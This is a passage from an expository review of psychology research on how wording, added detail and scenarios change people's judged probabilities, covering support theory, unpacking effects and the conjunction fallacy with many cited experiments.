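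But payments may not reflect judged probabilities. People may pay more for terrorism cover because terrorism frightens them, without thinking it more likely. They may suspect that a policy covering "any reason" has exclusions in the small print, or they may just offer what insurance usually costs. The amounts are also a poor guide to probability. If the chance of dying on a flight is one in a million, a fair price for $100,000 of cover is ten cents, so a passenger who offers several dollars is either greatly overestimating the danger or paying for something else, such as peace of mind.

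McGraw and colleagues cite an experiment in which people couldn't tell which chemical plants were safer, even though the annual chance of a catastrophic accident ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1 million. If people are this insensitive to a hundredfold difference in risk, researchers can't convert a difference between two premiums into a ratio of probabilities. The flight insurance result is evidence that naming terrorism makes cover more attractive, but it doesn't show how much more likely people think an attack is.

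The effect on decisions seems weaker for travel. *From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026) reports three studies of how people estimate the carbon dioxide emissions of their journeys. In the first, unpacking the description into its components raised the estimates but only indirectly affected whether people switched from the plane to the train, through their intentions. Making the information personal had a direct effect on switching. The second study found subadditivity again, and people's confidence in their estimates helped to predict their intentions.

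In the third study, the results appeared only when people estimated emissions as a percentage, not in metric tons. This may be because few people know how many tons a journey produces, so their answers vary too much to show an effect of wording. A percentage gives everyone the same familiar range. An emissions estimate isn't a probability, so these studies extend support theory rather than test it on another hazard. Most other experiments ask for percentages, so it is worth checking whether their results also depend on the answer scale.

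### Does expertise reduce the effect?

The expert physicians and the search planners judged the kind of case they deal with at work, and both groups showed the effect. Hill also cites a 2003 study by Cahan and colleagues in which 65% of physicians showed subadditivity when judging the possible causes of one patient's chest pain. Expertise doesn't remove the effect, but testing whether it reduces the effect would require people with more and less experience to judge the same case. The heart attack experiments don't allow this comparison, because the physicians judged four outcomes and the students judged two.

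Hill compared the more experienced half of the planners, who had planned 48 searches on average, with the less experienced half, who had planned about three. The total for the parts exceeded the figure for the whole by an average of 42 points in the experienced group and 36 points in the other. The comparison is too imprecise to show whether experience made a difference, because each group had only 16 planners and their answers varied widely. The data are compatible with anything from an excess about 30 points smaller among experienced planners to one about 40 points larger.

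When the planners judged the whole again, 8 of the 16 experienced ones raised their figure, compared with 3 of the 16 others. This difference wasn't statistically significant either, and it is hard to say which group did better. Planners who raised their figure after thinking through the ways a hunter could have left the area may have been correcting a mistake. Hill points out that only a measure of accuracy could settle this.

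Experience may help more when people overlook a possibility than when they concentrate on one. Mechanics know more of the ways a car can fail, which may explain their small advantage in the fault-tree experiment. A cardiologist asked only whether a patient will live more than ten years already knows that the patient might not, so experience may help less there. No experiment described here tests this explanation directly.

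### Events below 1%

None of these experiments shows how wording affects judged probabilities below 1%. The lowest average that Redelmeier and colleagues report is 14%, for death in hospital. The lowest for a whole event in Hill's study is also 14%, and the five exits averaged about 14% each. Flight insurance concerns an event with a probability far below 1%, but the researchers measured payments rather than judged probabilities.

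Support theory suggests that the ratios should be larger for rare events. Hill found a ratio of 3.8 for the less likely possibility and 1.3 for the more likely one, which is consistent with this. But some planners may have misread the question about the exits, and the difference between the two excesses, measured in points, wasn't statistically significant. Both possibilities were also far more likely than 1%.

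Very small probabilities are hard to measure on a scale from 0 to 100, because people tend to answer in whole numbers and the smallest answer above zero is usually 1%. Suppose someone thinks that a hazard has ten possible causes and a total probability of one in a thousand. If they round every answer up to 1%, the causes will sum to ten times the figure for the whole, even if their beliefs are consistent. If they round every answer down to zero, no effect will appear. A study of such hazards would need a scale that allows much smaller answers, such as "1 in 10,000", and the chemical plant result suggests that many people would still struggle to tell those answers apart.

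### The figures side by side

The first four rows of the table come from Redelmeier and colleagues and the last four from Hill. The ratios aren't directly comparable, partly because the number of parts varies between rows. Also, when answers have to total 100%, a figure of 50% can at most double, while one of 19% could rise fivefold.

| What people judged | Who judged it | Comparison | Whole, or less detail | Sum of parts, or more detail | Ratio |
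|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain: a cause other than two named diagnoses | 59 house officers | Parts summed, with answers totalling 100% | 50% | 69% | 1.38 |
| Heart attack: four lengths of survival | 52 physicians | Parts summed | 100% (certain) | 164% | 1.64 |
| Heart attack: surviving or dying in hospital | 149 medical students | Parts summed | 100% (certain) | 99% | 0.99 |
| Fever and headache: share recommending a scan | 148 medical students | Same case in more detail | 20% | 32% | 1.60 |
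| Hunter outside the search area: five exits | 16 planners | Parts summed | 19% | 72% | 3.79 |
| Hunter inside the search area: five segments | 16 planners | Parts summed | 82% | 107% | 1.30 |
| Hunter outside, before and after judging the exits | 16 planners | Same event judged twice | 19% | 22% | 1.16 |
| Hunter inside, before and after judging the segments | 16 planners | Same event judged twice | 81% | 85% | 1.05 |

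## Why can a detailed disaster story seem likelier than the general event?

Naming the cause of a flood narrows the event, because floods with other causes no longer count. Its probability should fall or stay the same. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked students and professional forecasters to estimate the probabilities of disasters and political crises with and without a named cause, and respondents gave higher estimates for the versions with a cause. Some of these estimates were below 1%, lower than any in the medical and search-planning experiments.

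### Earthquakes, invasions and oil

That April, 245 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia judged how likely various events were to happen in 1983. Half judged the probability of a massive flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half judged the probability of an earthquake in California causing a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people. Any flood that fits the second description also fits the first, but the students gave the earthquake version the higher probability.

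In July, Tversky and Kahneman put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another judged the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and that suspension. Poland was under martial law at the time, so an invasion seemed plausible. Another pair of questions concerned a 30% fall in American oil consumption, with or without a dramatic rise in oil prices.

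| General event | Average | Same event with a cause added | Average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood in North America drowning over 1,000 people | 2.2% | Earthquake in California causing such a flood | 3.1% | 1.4 |
| Break in US-Soviet relations | 0.14% | Russian invasion of Poland and a break in relations | 0.47% | 3.4 |
| 30% fall in US oil consumption | 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices and a 30% fall in consumption | 0.36% | 1.6 |

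All three differences were statistically significant. The averages are geometric means, calculated by multiplying n answers together and taking the nth root. Answers of 0.1% and 10% have a geometric mean of 1% and an ordinary mean of about 5%. The geometric mean is usually more informative for rare events because a few answers of 25% affect it less.

Participants answered on a nine-step scale that ran from "less than .01%" to "50% or more", so they could express very small probabilities. But the scale may have influenced their answers. Its middle step was 2%, close to both flood averages, and people who have no idea how likely a flood is may choose something near the middle. The averages are therefore weak evidence of how much flooding the students expected. The difference between them is better evidence, because both groups used the same scale.

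### How a cause makes the outcome easier to believe

Someone who reads only about a massive flood has to think of a way for more than 1,000 people to drown, while someone who reads about the earthquake already has a cause, and one that people in 1982 expected sooner or later. Tversky and Kahneman propose that people then judge how strongly the cause would lead to the outcome, and that this impression raises their probability estimate.

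The probability that both events happen is the probability of the cause multiplied by the probability of the outcome given the cause:

P(earthquake and flood) = P(earthquake) × P(flood given earthquake)

Suppose a student thinks a major earthquake in California has a 10% chance of happening in 1983, and that such an earthquake would have a 5% chance of causing a flood that deadly. The student should multiply the two and put the chance of an earthquake causing such a flood at 0.5%. But the 5% comes to mind more easily than the product and can act as an anchor. If the student starts at 5% and adjusts down only to 3%, the answer is six times too high.

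If this explanation is right, breaking the link between the two events should make the error less common. Tversky and Kahneman tested this with a fictional health survey of men of all ages in British Columbia. They asked 115 students whether it was more probable that Mr. F. had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. Of these students, 58% chose the second option. For another 90 students, the second option was that Mr. F. had had a heart attack and that Mr. G., an unrelated man in the survey, was over 55. Only 29% chose it. As men picked at random, Mr. F. and Mr. G. are equally likely to be over 55, so the difference must come from the link between age and heart attacks. Something else, such as careless reading, must explain why 29% still made the error.

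Adding a motive has a similar effect. In another problem, 171 students read about a businessman with a smuggling conviction who was under police investigation, and ranked what the police might conclude. When one possibility was that he had killed an employee, 23% of students ranked it above his being a drug addict. This rose to 50% when the possibility was that he had done so to stop the employee talking to the police. The second version excludes killings for revenge or in self-defence, so it should have ranked lower.

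Tversky and Kahneman concluded from several problems of this kind that a cause or motive tends to raise the judged probability if it explains the outcome reasonably well, seems fairly likely itself and would not have come to mind anyway. They suggest that the last condition explains why the effect was smaller for oil than for Poland. A person who imagines a huge fall in oil consumption probably thinks of high prices unprompted. The flood results fit this explanation less well. An earthquake seems a less obvious cause of a flood than high prices are of a fall in consumption, yet the ratio was lowest for the flood. But students answered the flood question on a different occasion, so the ratios may not be comparable.

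The order in which reasons come to mind may matter too. Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) describe a 1984 study by Stephen Hoch in which people listed reasons why a future event might happen and reasons why it might not. The side they considered first influenced their judgments more. A disaster scenario gives readers a reason to expect the disaster before they have thought of any reason not to. Koriat and colleagues also cite evidence that explaining how things could turn out differently helps correct the bias.

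### Did people misread the question?

The forecasters who read about Poland may instead have estimated how likely a break in relations would be if Russia invaded. That probability can reasonably be higher than the overall probability of a break. If they read the question this way, they made no error of probability.

Tversky and Kahneman tested this with another version of the health survey. They asked 147 students what percentage of the men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had a heart attack. Of these students, 65% made the error of giving a higher figure for the second group. The researchers then explicitly asked 55 other students what percentage of the men over 55 had had a heart attack. Their average answer was 59%, while the students who had made the error gave an average of 45% for men who were both over 55 and had had a heart attack. If everyone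 who made the error had simply misread the second question this way, the two averages should have been about the same.

This shows that not all of them misread the question, but some may have. If half of those who made the error had misread it and answered 59%, and the other half had understood it and answered 31%, their average would also have been 45%.

The Poland result leaves a similar doubt, because a minority of forecasters could have produced the whole difference by judging how likely a diplomatic break would be after an invasion. If 23% of the group had misread the question this way and answered 25%, and everyone else had answered 0.14%, the geometric mean would still have been 0.47%. The published averages don't rule this out, although 0.47% is too low for most of the group to have misread the question, since few analysts would give a diplomatic break less than a 1% chance after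 an invasion. The earthquake question is harder to misread in this way, because it describes an earthquake "causing" a flood, which makes the two a single sequence of events.

People might instead misread the broader statement. Someone who sees "Linda is a bank teller" next to "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" may take the first to mean that she isn't a feminist. This misreading can't explain the flood and Poland results, because nobody in those studies saw both versions. It doesn't seem to explain most of the side-by-side results either. Tversky and Kahneman asked physicians to rank a patient's possible symptoms by likelihood, and an average of 91% ranked the combination of a typical and an untypical symptom above the untypical one alone. Of the 62 physicians asked how they had understood a single symptom, 60 said they took it to be one of the patient's symptoms,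 not the only one.

A betting experiment avoids the words "probable" and "and". The researchers described 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Students chose a sequence and would win $25 if it turned up. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start, so it couldn't turn up unless the shorter one did. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% bet on the longer sequence. The extra green makes it look more like what the die would produce, since most of the faces are green. The result shows that the error doesn't depend on ambiguous words, but it provides no evidence about causes.

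Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer later argued that "probable" has several everyday meanings, including "plausible" and "supported by evidence". A detailed story can be more plausible than a bare outcome. They favoured questions about numbers of people, such as how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers. In one experiment, this wording reduced the share of wrong answers from 85% to about 20%. Tversky and Kahneman had already found a similar effect when they asked how many of 100 men in the health survey fell into each group. The error rate was 25%, and it fell to 11% when students first estimated how many of the men were over 55.

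But asking about numbers of people both removes an ambiguity and makes it easier to see that the feminist bank tellers are a subset of the bank tellers. If people then make fewer errors, we can't tell which change helped. Later results were also mixed. Some researchers, including Katya Tentori, Nicolao Bonini and Daniel Osherson in 2004, found about as many errors with numbers of people as with probabilities. Others have tried many ways of preventing misreadings, and none has made the error disappear. It also seems unlikely that people took the flood and Poland questions to be asking what was plausible, since they answered in percentages.

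People may also be judging how informative a statement is instead of how likely it is. A forecast that inflation will be between 6% and 9% is more informative than one of 3% to 12%, but more likely to be wrong. Tversky and Kahneman accept that a speaker who wants to be helpful can reasonably prefer the more detailed statement. They don't think this fully explains the errors, because people also make them when they estimate numbers and choose bets. Still, professional forecasters often have to be informative, and that habit could influence their judgments of probability.

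Misreading probably explains some of these errors, particularly with Linda and the health survey. It seems a poor explanation for the flood result, because each student saw only one version and the wording is hard to misread.

### Why this is not an unpacking effect

When a list of causes raises people's estimate of the probability of a flood, they are still judging the same event, and the higher estimate may be more accurate because the list may have reminded them of something relevant. But a flood caused by an earthquake cannot be more probable than a flood of any kind, whatever people are reminded of. The same reasoning applies when people offer more for insurance against terrorism than for insurance against any cause, since the broader policy also covers terrorism.

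The two errors may still have a common source. Students who judged the general flood probably didn't think of earthquakes, just as drivers who saw a fault tree without a battery branch seem not to have thought enough about batteries. Support theory allows a packed description to have less support than one of its parts, because it requires only that the description's support not exceed the total for all its parts. So "a massive flood" could have less support than "an earthquake causing a flood" if few people think of the earthquake unprompted.

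A third group could separate the two effects by judging a massive flood "caused by an earthquake, a hurricane or anything else". If their average matched or exceeded the 3.1% for the earthquake flood, forgetting could explain the whole difference. If it was lower, the earthquake story would also seem to be persuasive in itself. Tversky and Kahneman didn't include such a group, but their Linda study included a similar one. Mentioning feminism with the words "whether or not" raised the rating for the bank teller, and stating outright that she was a feminist raised it further.

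The size of the error is also harder to see when one event is only part of the other, because the difference between the two judged probabilities understates the error. If both descriptions covered the same event, that difference would be the whole error. Suppose the students believed that half of all floods this deadly would result from earthquakes in California. They should then have judged the general flood twice as likely as the earthquake flood. They judged it about 0.7 times as likely, so their answers were off by a factor of about 2.8.

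Tversky and Kahneman asked students how many seven-letter words of a certain form appear in four pages of a novel. The median estimate was 13.4 for words ending in "ing" and 4.7 for words with "n" as the sixth letter, even though every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter. The second estimate would have to be about three times as large to be consistent with the first. If the students thought that only half of the words with "n" in that position end in "ing", it would have to be about six times as large.

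Analysts who use scenarios to estimate the risk of nuclear accidents, revolutions and now AI catastrophes usually try to make their scenarios convincing by adding causes and consequences. But each added detail leaves fewer ways for the scenario to come true. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can help people think of possibilities and see that an outcome is feasible, but warn that estimates based on them favour outcomes that require a series of likely steps over outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways. For example, a plan with five independent steps, each with an 80% chance of success, will fail about two-thirds of the time, but it is easier to tell a story in which it works.

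### Does a vivid picture do more than supply a cause?

The earthquake in the flood question gives people both a cause and something dramatic to picture. Studies of imagination can help separate the effects of the two, because participants picture an outcome without being given a new reason for it.

Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Students who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory was more likely than students who imagined Ford winning did. Some students also explained the result they had imagined, but their predictions did not differ from those of students who had only imagined it.

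Carroll attributes the effect to the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge an event more likely when it comes to mind easily. On this account, people don't need to work out a causal story for the event to seem likelier. But the evidence that explanations add nothing is fairly weak. The 97 participants were split by candidate and by whether they explained the result, so each group had only about 24 people, too few to detect a small difference. The students who only imagined the result may also have thought of reasons for it unprompted.

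In a second experiment, Carroll asked 93 undergraduates to imagine a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, a prestigious match at the end of the season, but they didn't predict a better win-loss record. Perhaps an invitation is easier to picture than a record, or fans may already have firm ideas about how many games their team will win.

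Imagining an outcome can also make it seem less likely. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) had people imagine getting a disease whose symptoms were either easy to picture, such as a headache, or hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Imagining the easy symptoms made the disease seem more likely, and imagining the hard ones made it seem less likely. People who try and fail to picture a disease may take the difficulty as a sign that they won't get it. Imagining alone therefore can't explain the earlier results, and how easily people can picture the outcome seems to matter more.

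The same pattern appears when people judge a coincidence. In *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, mock jurors gave more weight to a murder defendant's claim that a DNA match was only a coincidence when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would also match. Jurors don't need a story about how a coincidence happens, so this study provides better evidence than the earthquake study that examples can affect judgments without suggesting a cause.

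The effect of imagining a scenario may also depend on who imagines it. In *Imagining a personalized scenario selectively increases perceived risk of viral transmission*, Sinclair, Stanley and colleagues (2021) report that the exercise raised perceived risk among older adults in particular. An average for a mixed group could hide such a difference.

Vividness in a narrower sense means presenting the same information in a more concrete or striking way. In 1980 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross argued that vivid information influences people more than dull information. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the experiments in 1982 and found little support for this as a general rule, although other studies suggest that people remember vivid information better. In *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments*, Kisielius and Sternthal (1984) note that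 vividness made messages more persuasive in some experiments, less persuasive in others and had no effect in the rest. They argue that the result depends on whether the thoughts that come to mind favour the message. A lurid account of a dam failure might make one reader think of weak dams and another of the engineers who inspect them.

*Beyond the obvious* challenges this negative verdict, citing several studies in which people gave vivid information too much weight. It defines vivid information as concrete, emotionally rich and easy to picture, and gives a company's benefits as an example of less vivid information. But a vivid story often also contains facts that a dry list leaves out, so a fair test of vividness would have to give both groups the same facts. Much of this research also measures persuasion or attitudes, so it provides little evidence of how much a vivid description would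 change a stated probability.

Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher (2006), in *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication*, showed some participants photographs of houses in a flooded region. These participants perceived a greater risk of flooding than a control group did. The photographs showed the result of a flood, not its cause, so it seems that an image can raise perceived risk without a causal story.

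Perceived risk isn't the same as probability. Yadav repeated the flood experiment with earthquakes in a student project, *Interpretation of Risk Communication using Affect and Availability Heuristics*. Yadav told participants the probability of an earthquake, showed them two photographs for 30 seconds, and asked them to rate from 1 to 10 how risky it would be to live in the area. People who already know the probability have little reason to change it after seeing a ruined house. But they may still rate the risk higher because the photograph gave them a better idea of the damage or frightened them.

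Keller and colleagues also found that people perceived more danger when told the risk over a long period, such as 30 years, than over a single year. Yadav reports that one such comparison used 1% within one year and 26% within 30 years. If each year's risk is independent, these figures describe the same hazard, since 1 − 0.99³⁰ is about 26%. The larger number alone could have raised the ratings, without people picturing a disaster or thinking of a cause. The higher rating could also be sensible if one group imagined living with the hazard for a year and the other for 30.

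Imagining an outcome can therefore make it seem more likely even when no cause is given, at least if the outcome is easy to picture. There is much weaker evidence that presenting an outcome vividly has the same effect. The earthquake in the flood question probably worked mainly by giving people a believable cause for the flood, but no experiment discussed here compares it with an equally dramatic detail that doesn't explain the flood.

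### Does a higher figure express worry?

Slovic and Peters (2006), in *Risk perception and affect*, distinguish between analysing a risk and relying on immediate feelings about it. Psychologists call this reliance on feelings the affect heuristic. It suggests another explanation for the effects of description. A list of ways to drown may frighten people, and they may express that fear by giving a higher probability.

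That could well happen, but a higher figure after unpacking isn't evidence of it, because similar effects occur with subjects that worry nobody. Separate judgments add up to too much when people guess a student's major or the number of children in a family. People even rate a narrower event above a broader one when the subject is tennis. A group of 93 people considered in 1980 what would happen if Björn Borg, then the dominant player, reached the next Wimbledon final, and 72% thought he was more likely to lose the first set but win the match than to lose the first set.

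Ease of recall explains the estimates of words in a novel. Tversky and Kahneman gave students 60 seconds to write down seven-letter words of each kind, and the students thought of an average of 6.4 ending in "ing" but only 2.9 with "n" as the sixth letter. The words that were easier to recall also seemed more common, and fear played no part. Listing the causes of a flood could work the same way, by bringing more floods to mind.

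These neutral cases show that the effect can occur without worry, but worry may still contribute to it. A researcher could test this by comparing a frightening event with a dull one that people judge equally likely, using lists of the same length. If a list raised the judged probability of a flood from 10% to 16%, and a similar list raised that of a delayed parcel from 10% to 13%, worry might account for the extra three points. But people may also find it easier to recall floods than delayed parcels, so the researcher would have to check how easily examples of each came to mind.

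Asking people how worried they are would help, but a correlation between worry and the judged probability wouldn't show that worry raised the judgment. People who think a flood is likely have good reason to worry about it, and recalling past floods could raise both. *How do people judge risk?* (2021) reports data suggesting that recalling cases changes people's feelings, which then change their judgments of risk. If so, memory and emotion are compatible explanations, because the list may bring to mind cases that make people worry, and that worry may then raise the probability they give.

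A stronger test would give people another explanation for their unease. *The availability heuristic revisited* reports a similar memory experiment with 28 undergraduates. Students who believed something irrelevant in the situation was making examples easier to recall gave the lowest estimates of frequency, and those who believed it was making recall harder gave the highest. They seem to have treated ease of recall as evidence only when they had no other explanation for it.

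The same method could test whether anxiety explains the effect. A researcher could play music while people read a list of the causes of a flood and judge its probability, and tell half of them that the music makes most listeners uneasy. If the list raises estimates by making people anxious, those who blame the music for their anxiety should give lower estimates. If both groups give the same estimate, anxiety probably isn't the reason, as long as the list did make them anxious and they believed the researcher's claim about the music.

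Researchers would also need to measure worry separately from the percentage, because one can change without the other. Flugstad and Windschitl had people read a doctor's estimate of an operation's chance of success and the doctor's reasons for it. Those who read positive reasons were more optimistic than those who read negative reasons for the same estimate. A list of disasters could likewise make people more worried about a flood even if they still put its probability at 10%.

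## When does added detail lower the judged probability?

Under support theory, listing the causes of a flood can raise its judged probability but can't lower it. In 1999, two groups published results that don't fit the theory. Constantinos Hadjichristidis and colleagues found that students gave "death from a natural cause" a higher probability than "death from asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause", which covers the same deaths. Laura Macchi, Daniel Osherson and David Krantz found that the probabilities people give to two complementary statements can sum to less than 100%.

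### When two statements fall short of 100%

Macchi and colleagues asked about facts that few people know. Suppose one group judges the probability that the river Lena carries more water than the river Ob, and another group judges the probability that the Ob carries more than the Lena. Barring an exact tie, one of the statements must be true, so the two probabilities should add up to 100%. If both groups average 40%, the total is only 80%, and the judgments are superadditive.

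Support theory can't produce this result, because its formula makes the two answers sum to 100% whatever the supports are. For both to get 40%, each river would need 1.5 times as much support when it is the alternative as when it is the focal hypothesis, since 2 / (2 + 3) is 40%. Support would then depend on a description's role in the question as well as on its wording. The formula that Koehler and colleagues used for the enhancement effect can't produce the result either, because it can reduce the support for the alternative but never increase it.

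People may look for evidence that the Lena River is larger than the Ob, find none, and give a low probability without noticing that they have no evidence for the Ob either. Plentiful but conflicting evidence can have the opposite effect. Lagnado and Sloman, in *Inside and outside probability judgment*, describe a 2002 study by Yamagishi in which people read about Rhonda, who cared about social justice but was also pro-life and active in her church. The probabilities people gave for such a person belonging and not belonging to a group could sum to more than 100%.

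Windschitl (2000), in *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity of Perceived Certainty*, argues that asking for a number helps the two probabilities sum to 100%, because people who have to divide a 100-point scale between two hypotheses are more likely to weigh the evidence for both. If so, the usual total of 100% may partly reflect how researchers ask the question. The shortfall that Macchi and colleagues found would also be harder to dismiss, because asking for a probability should have prompted people to consider both statements.

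### Tarantulas, horses and other pets

The finding about asthma and the flu more directly challenges the idea that detail raises judged probability, because it compares two descriptions of one event. A follow-up, *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* (Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski, 2001), tested whether the choice of examples matters. The researchers gave booklets of eight problems to 162 first-year students in Durham, England, and Greensboro, North Carolina. One problem described Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals, and asked how likely she was to hate some types of pets rather than love all pets.

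Some students saw this packed description. Others saw a version that named either tarantulas, a typical example of a pet a child might hate, or horses, an atypical one. Two more groups judged the packed description after spending a minute memorising a word list that included one of the examples. The table shows the wording of Sarah's problem, but the averages cover seven problems. The researchers dropped an eighth because students' ratings of how typical its examples were came out the reverse of what they expected.

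| What the students judged | Average |
|---|---|
| Sarah hates some types of pets | 56.2% |
| Sarah hates tarantulas or some other types of pets | 57.3% |
| Sarah hates horses or some other types of pets | 44.6% |
| Sarah hates some types of pets (after memorising "tarantulas") | 55.1% |
| Sarah hates some types of pets (after memorising "horses") | 55.0% |

Naming a typical example made almost no difference, but naming an atypical one lowered the average by about 12 points. The researchers call this fall superadditivity, but we call it a downward unpacking effect because both questions concern the same event. The fall was clear across students and statistically significant across the seven problems. The contrast between typical and atypical examples was less reliable across problems than across students, so a different set of problems might have produced a larger or smaller effect.

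Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, also found that listing typical examples had no effect, while listing atypical ones lowered the judged probability. For example, people judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from "a disease". Two experiments in *Where do hypotheses come from?* (2016) both raised and lowered judged probabilities in the same task by varying how typical the examples were.

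### Why an atypical example can lower the figure

Sloman and colleagues suggest that people interpret a category narrowly. Someone who reads "a disease" probably thinks of cancer and heart disease. Someone who reads "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" thinks mainly of the three named diseases and may give little thought to cancer, even though "any other disease" includes it. Under support theory, people consider the named cases in addition to the ones they would have thought of anyway, but Sloman and colleagues propose that the named cases can replace those.

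The results with memorised words give some support to this explanation. Students who had just studied the word "horses" gave about the same answer as students who hadn't, so an example had to be in the question, not just in memory, to change the judgment. But the students may not have connected a word on a memory list with Sarah's pets, so the test doesn't show that remembering a relevant case never matters.

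If examples replace one another, an atypical example will also raise the judged probability when the evidence for it seems stronger than the evidence for whatever it replaces. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai report in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment* that Sloman and colleagues confirmed this prediction too.

Estimates of time show a similar pattern. In *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas asked 152 students how many minutes they would need to format a dictionary entry. Estimates were lowest when the question mentioned adding italics and boldface, which is quick, and highest when it mentioned inserting phonetic characters, which is slow. Only the lower estimates differed statistically significantly from those for a question that gave no examples.

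Judged probability also depends on how similar the examples are to one another. Participants in the diversity experiments judged how likely a randomly chosen Italian businessman was to travel to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague, or some other European city", or to "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki, or some other European city". The researchers had matched the cities for how typical they were and how likely a visit seemed. In a study of 131 people who judged 12 events of this kind, the average was about 54% with diverse examples and 49% with similar ones. In an earlier pilot, the average for a group that saw no examples fell between the other two. Similar examples may therefore lower the judged probability and diverse ones raise it, compared with giving no examples, but the pilot had only about 30 people in each group.

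People may have misunderstood the question. Someone who reads about Warsaw, Budapest and Prague may think it concerns only Eastern Europe, and would then be right to give a lower figure. To check this, the researchers asked 102 people whether a trip to Spain, for example, would fit a prediction that Maria would go on holiday to "Austria, Germany, Switzerland or some other European country". People who saw similar examples classified every trip or other case correctly for an average of 9.6 of the 12 events, compared with 10.6 for those who saw diverse examples. Some people therefore did read the category too narrowly, but the misreadings were concentrated in three of the events, and the effect of diverse examples was not significantly different for the other nine.

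A lottery leaves less room for misunderstanding. The researchers asked 297 people to imagine someone who had bought every ticket numbered above 50 in a 100-ticket lottery. One group judged the chance that this person would win with ticket 70, 72, 74 or any of their other tickets. The other group's question named tickets 57, 74 and 89 instead. The chance is 50% either way, but the average rating was 3.68 out of 6 for the first list and 3.98 for the second. The difference is small, but confusion about which tickets count can't easily explain it.

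It is less clear why diversity has this effect. When 494 people listed further examples of a category, those who had seen diverse examples drew on slightly more subcategories (an average of 3.0, compared with 2.8). But this difference didn't account for the higher probabilities they gave.

### How support theorists have responded

Yuval Rottenstreich, who revised support theory with Tversky in 1997, co-wrote the 2004 paper, in which he and his colleagues accept that the theory can't explain the results in its current form. According to Hadjichristidis and colleagues, Rottenstreich and Tversky had earlier predicted an upward unpacking effect in three problems but found it in only two. In one of those two, people gave a higher probability to "a not guilty verdict or a hung jury" than to a trial not ending in a guilty verdict. Rottenstreich and Tversky's explanation was that people reading the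 packed description may not have thought of a hung jury. This suggests that a list raises the judged probability when it names a believable possibility that people had overlooked.

Two ideas in the revised theory, repacking and anchoring, might help explain the lower judgments. Repacking can explain why typical examples have no effect, because a person who reads "tarantulas or some other types of pets" may think "pets she might hate" and judge the probability of that instead. But someone who repacks the atypical list in this way should also give the packed answer, not a lower one. Anchoring comes closer to explaining the lower answer. If people start from the weak case of horses and adjust too little for all other pets, their judgment could fall below the one for the packed description. Support theory would then have to give up its assumption that a list never has less support than the packed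 description it replaces.

Hadjichristidis and colleagues think minor changes to support theory would be enough to explain why added detail can lower a judgment. The theory could allow negative support, so that the thought of a child hating horses counts against the whole hypothesis. It could let named examples replace others. Or it could average the support for the examples instead of adding it up, since including another positive number can lower an average but not a sum.

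Averaging would also explain a result that Rottenstreich, Lyle Brenner and Sanjay Sood reported in 1999. People judged Linda, the outspoken philosophy graduate, more likely to be a journalist than to be "a journalist or a realtor", though the second description includes the first. People didn't make this error when they judged how likely a randomly selected American was to have one of these jobs. Hadjichristidis and colleagues therefore suggest that people average when they judge by resemblance and add when they judge by frequency.

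If that were right, listing atypical causes would be less likely to lower estimates for hazards that people judge by how often they happen. The estimates for deaths from asthma and the flu don't fit this neatly. People probably judge causes of death at least partly by how common they seem, yet the atypical list still lowered the estimate.

Support theory implies that separately judged parts sum to more than the whole, and that listing the cases of a single event raises its judged probability. Lagnado and Sloman conclude that the evidence strongly supports the first implication but not the second. Sloman led the 2004 study, so their conclusion is not independent of it, but it agrees with the results for doctors and search planners, whose largest ratios came from adding up separate answers.

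### Details that people already know

In the experiments on pets and diseases, listing examples lowered the judged probability by drawing attention to weak ones. Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, report six studies in which listing cases often made an event seem less likely, especially when those cases already came to mind easily. For example, everyone knows that an even roll of a die means two, four or six, so listing those numbers doesn't remind anyone of a possibility they had missed and only makes a simple event sound more complicated.

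Redden and Frederick propose that when added detail makes an event's description less simple, people take this as a sign that the event is unlikely. An event that takes more effort to read or think about may also seem harder to bring about, much as a disease seems less likely when its symptoms are hard to picture.

If people interpret categories narrowly, naming a typical case should leave the judged probability unchanged, but if complexity counts against an event, naming one should lower the probability. The results for tarantulas seem to favour the first prediction, but Redden and Frederick think complexity works against other effects of a list, such as bringing cases to mind. Little change in the average could therefore mean that the list had no effect, or that it had two effects that roughly cancelled out. To tell which, a study would have to vary how hard the description is to read while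 keeping the named cases the same.

### When each cause comes with a number

Uma Karmarkar and Daniella Kupor (2023) found what they called the unlikelihood effect, in which people judge an outcome less likely when they learn the probability of each way it could happen. In one of their 13 experiments, people read about a fictional infection from flea bites. One group read that 58% of people get it from a single kind of flea. Another group read about seven kinds, each responsible for a small percentage, such as 8% or 10%. The second group also read that everyone has a 58% chance of a bite that causes the infection, which was the sum of the seven percentages. Both groups answered on a slider from "not likely at all" to "extremely likely", and the second group gave lower answers.

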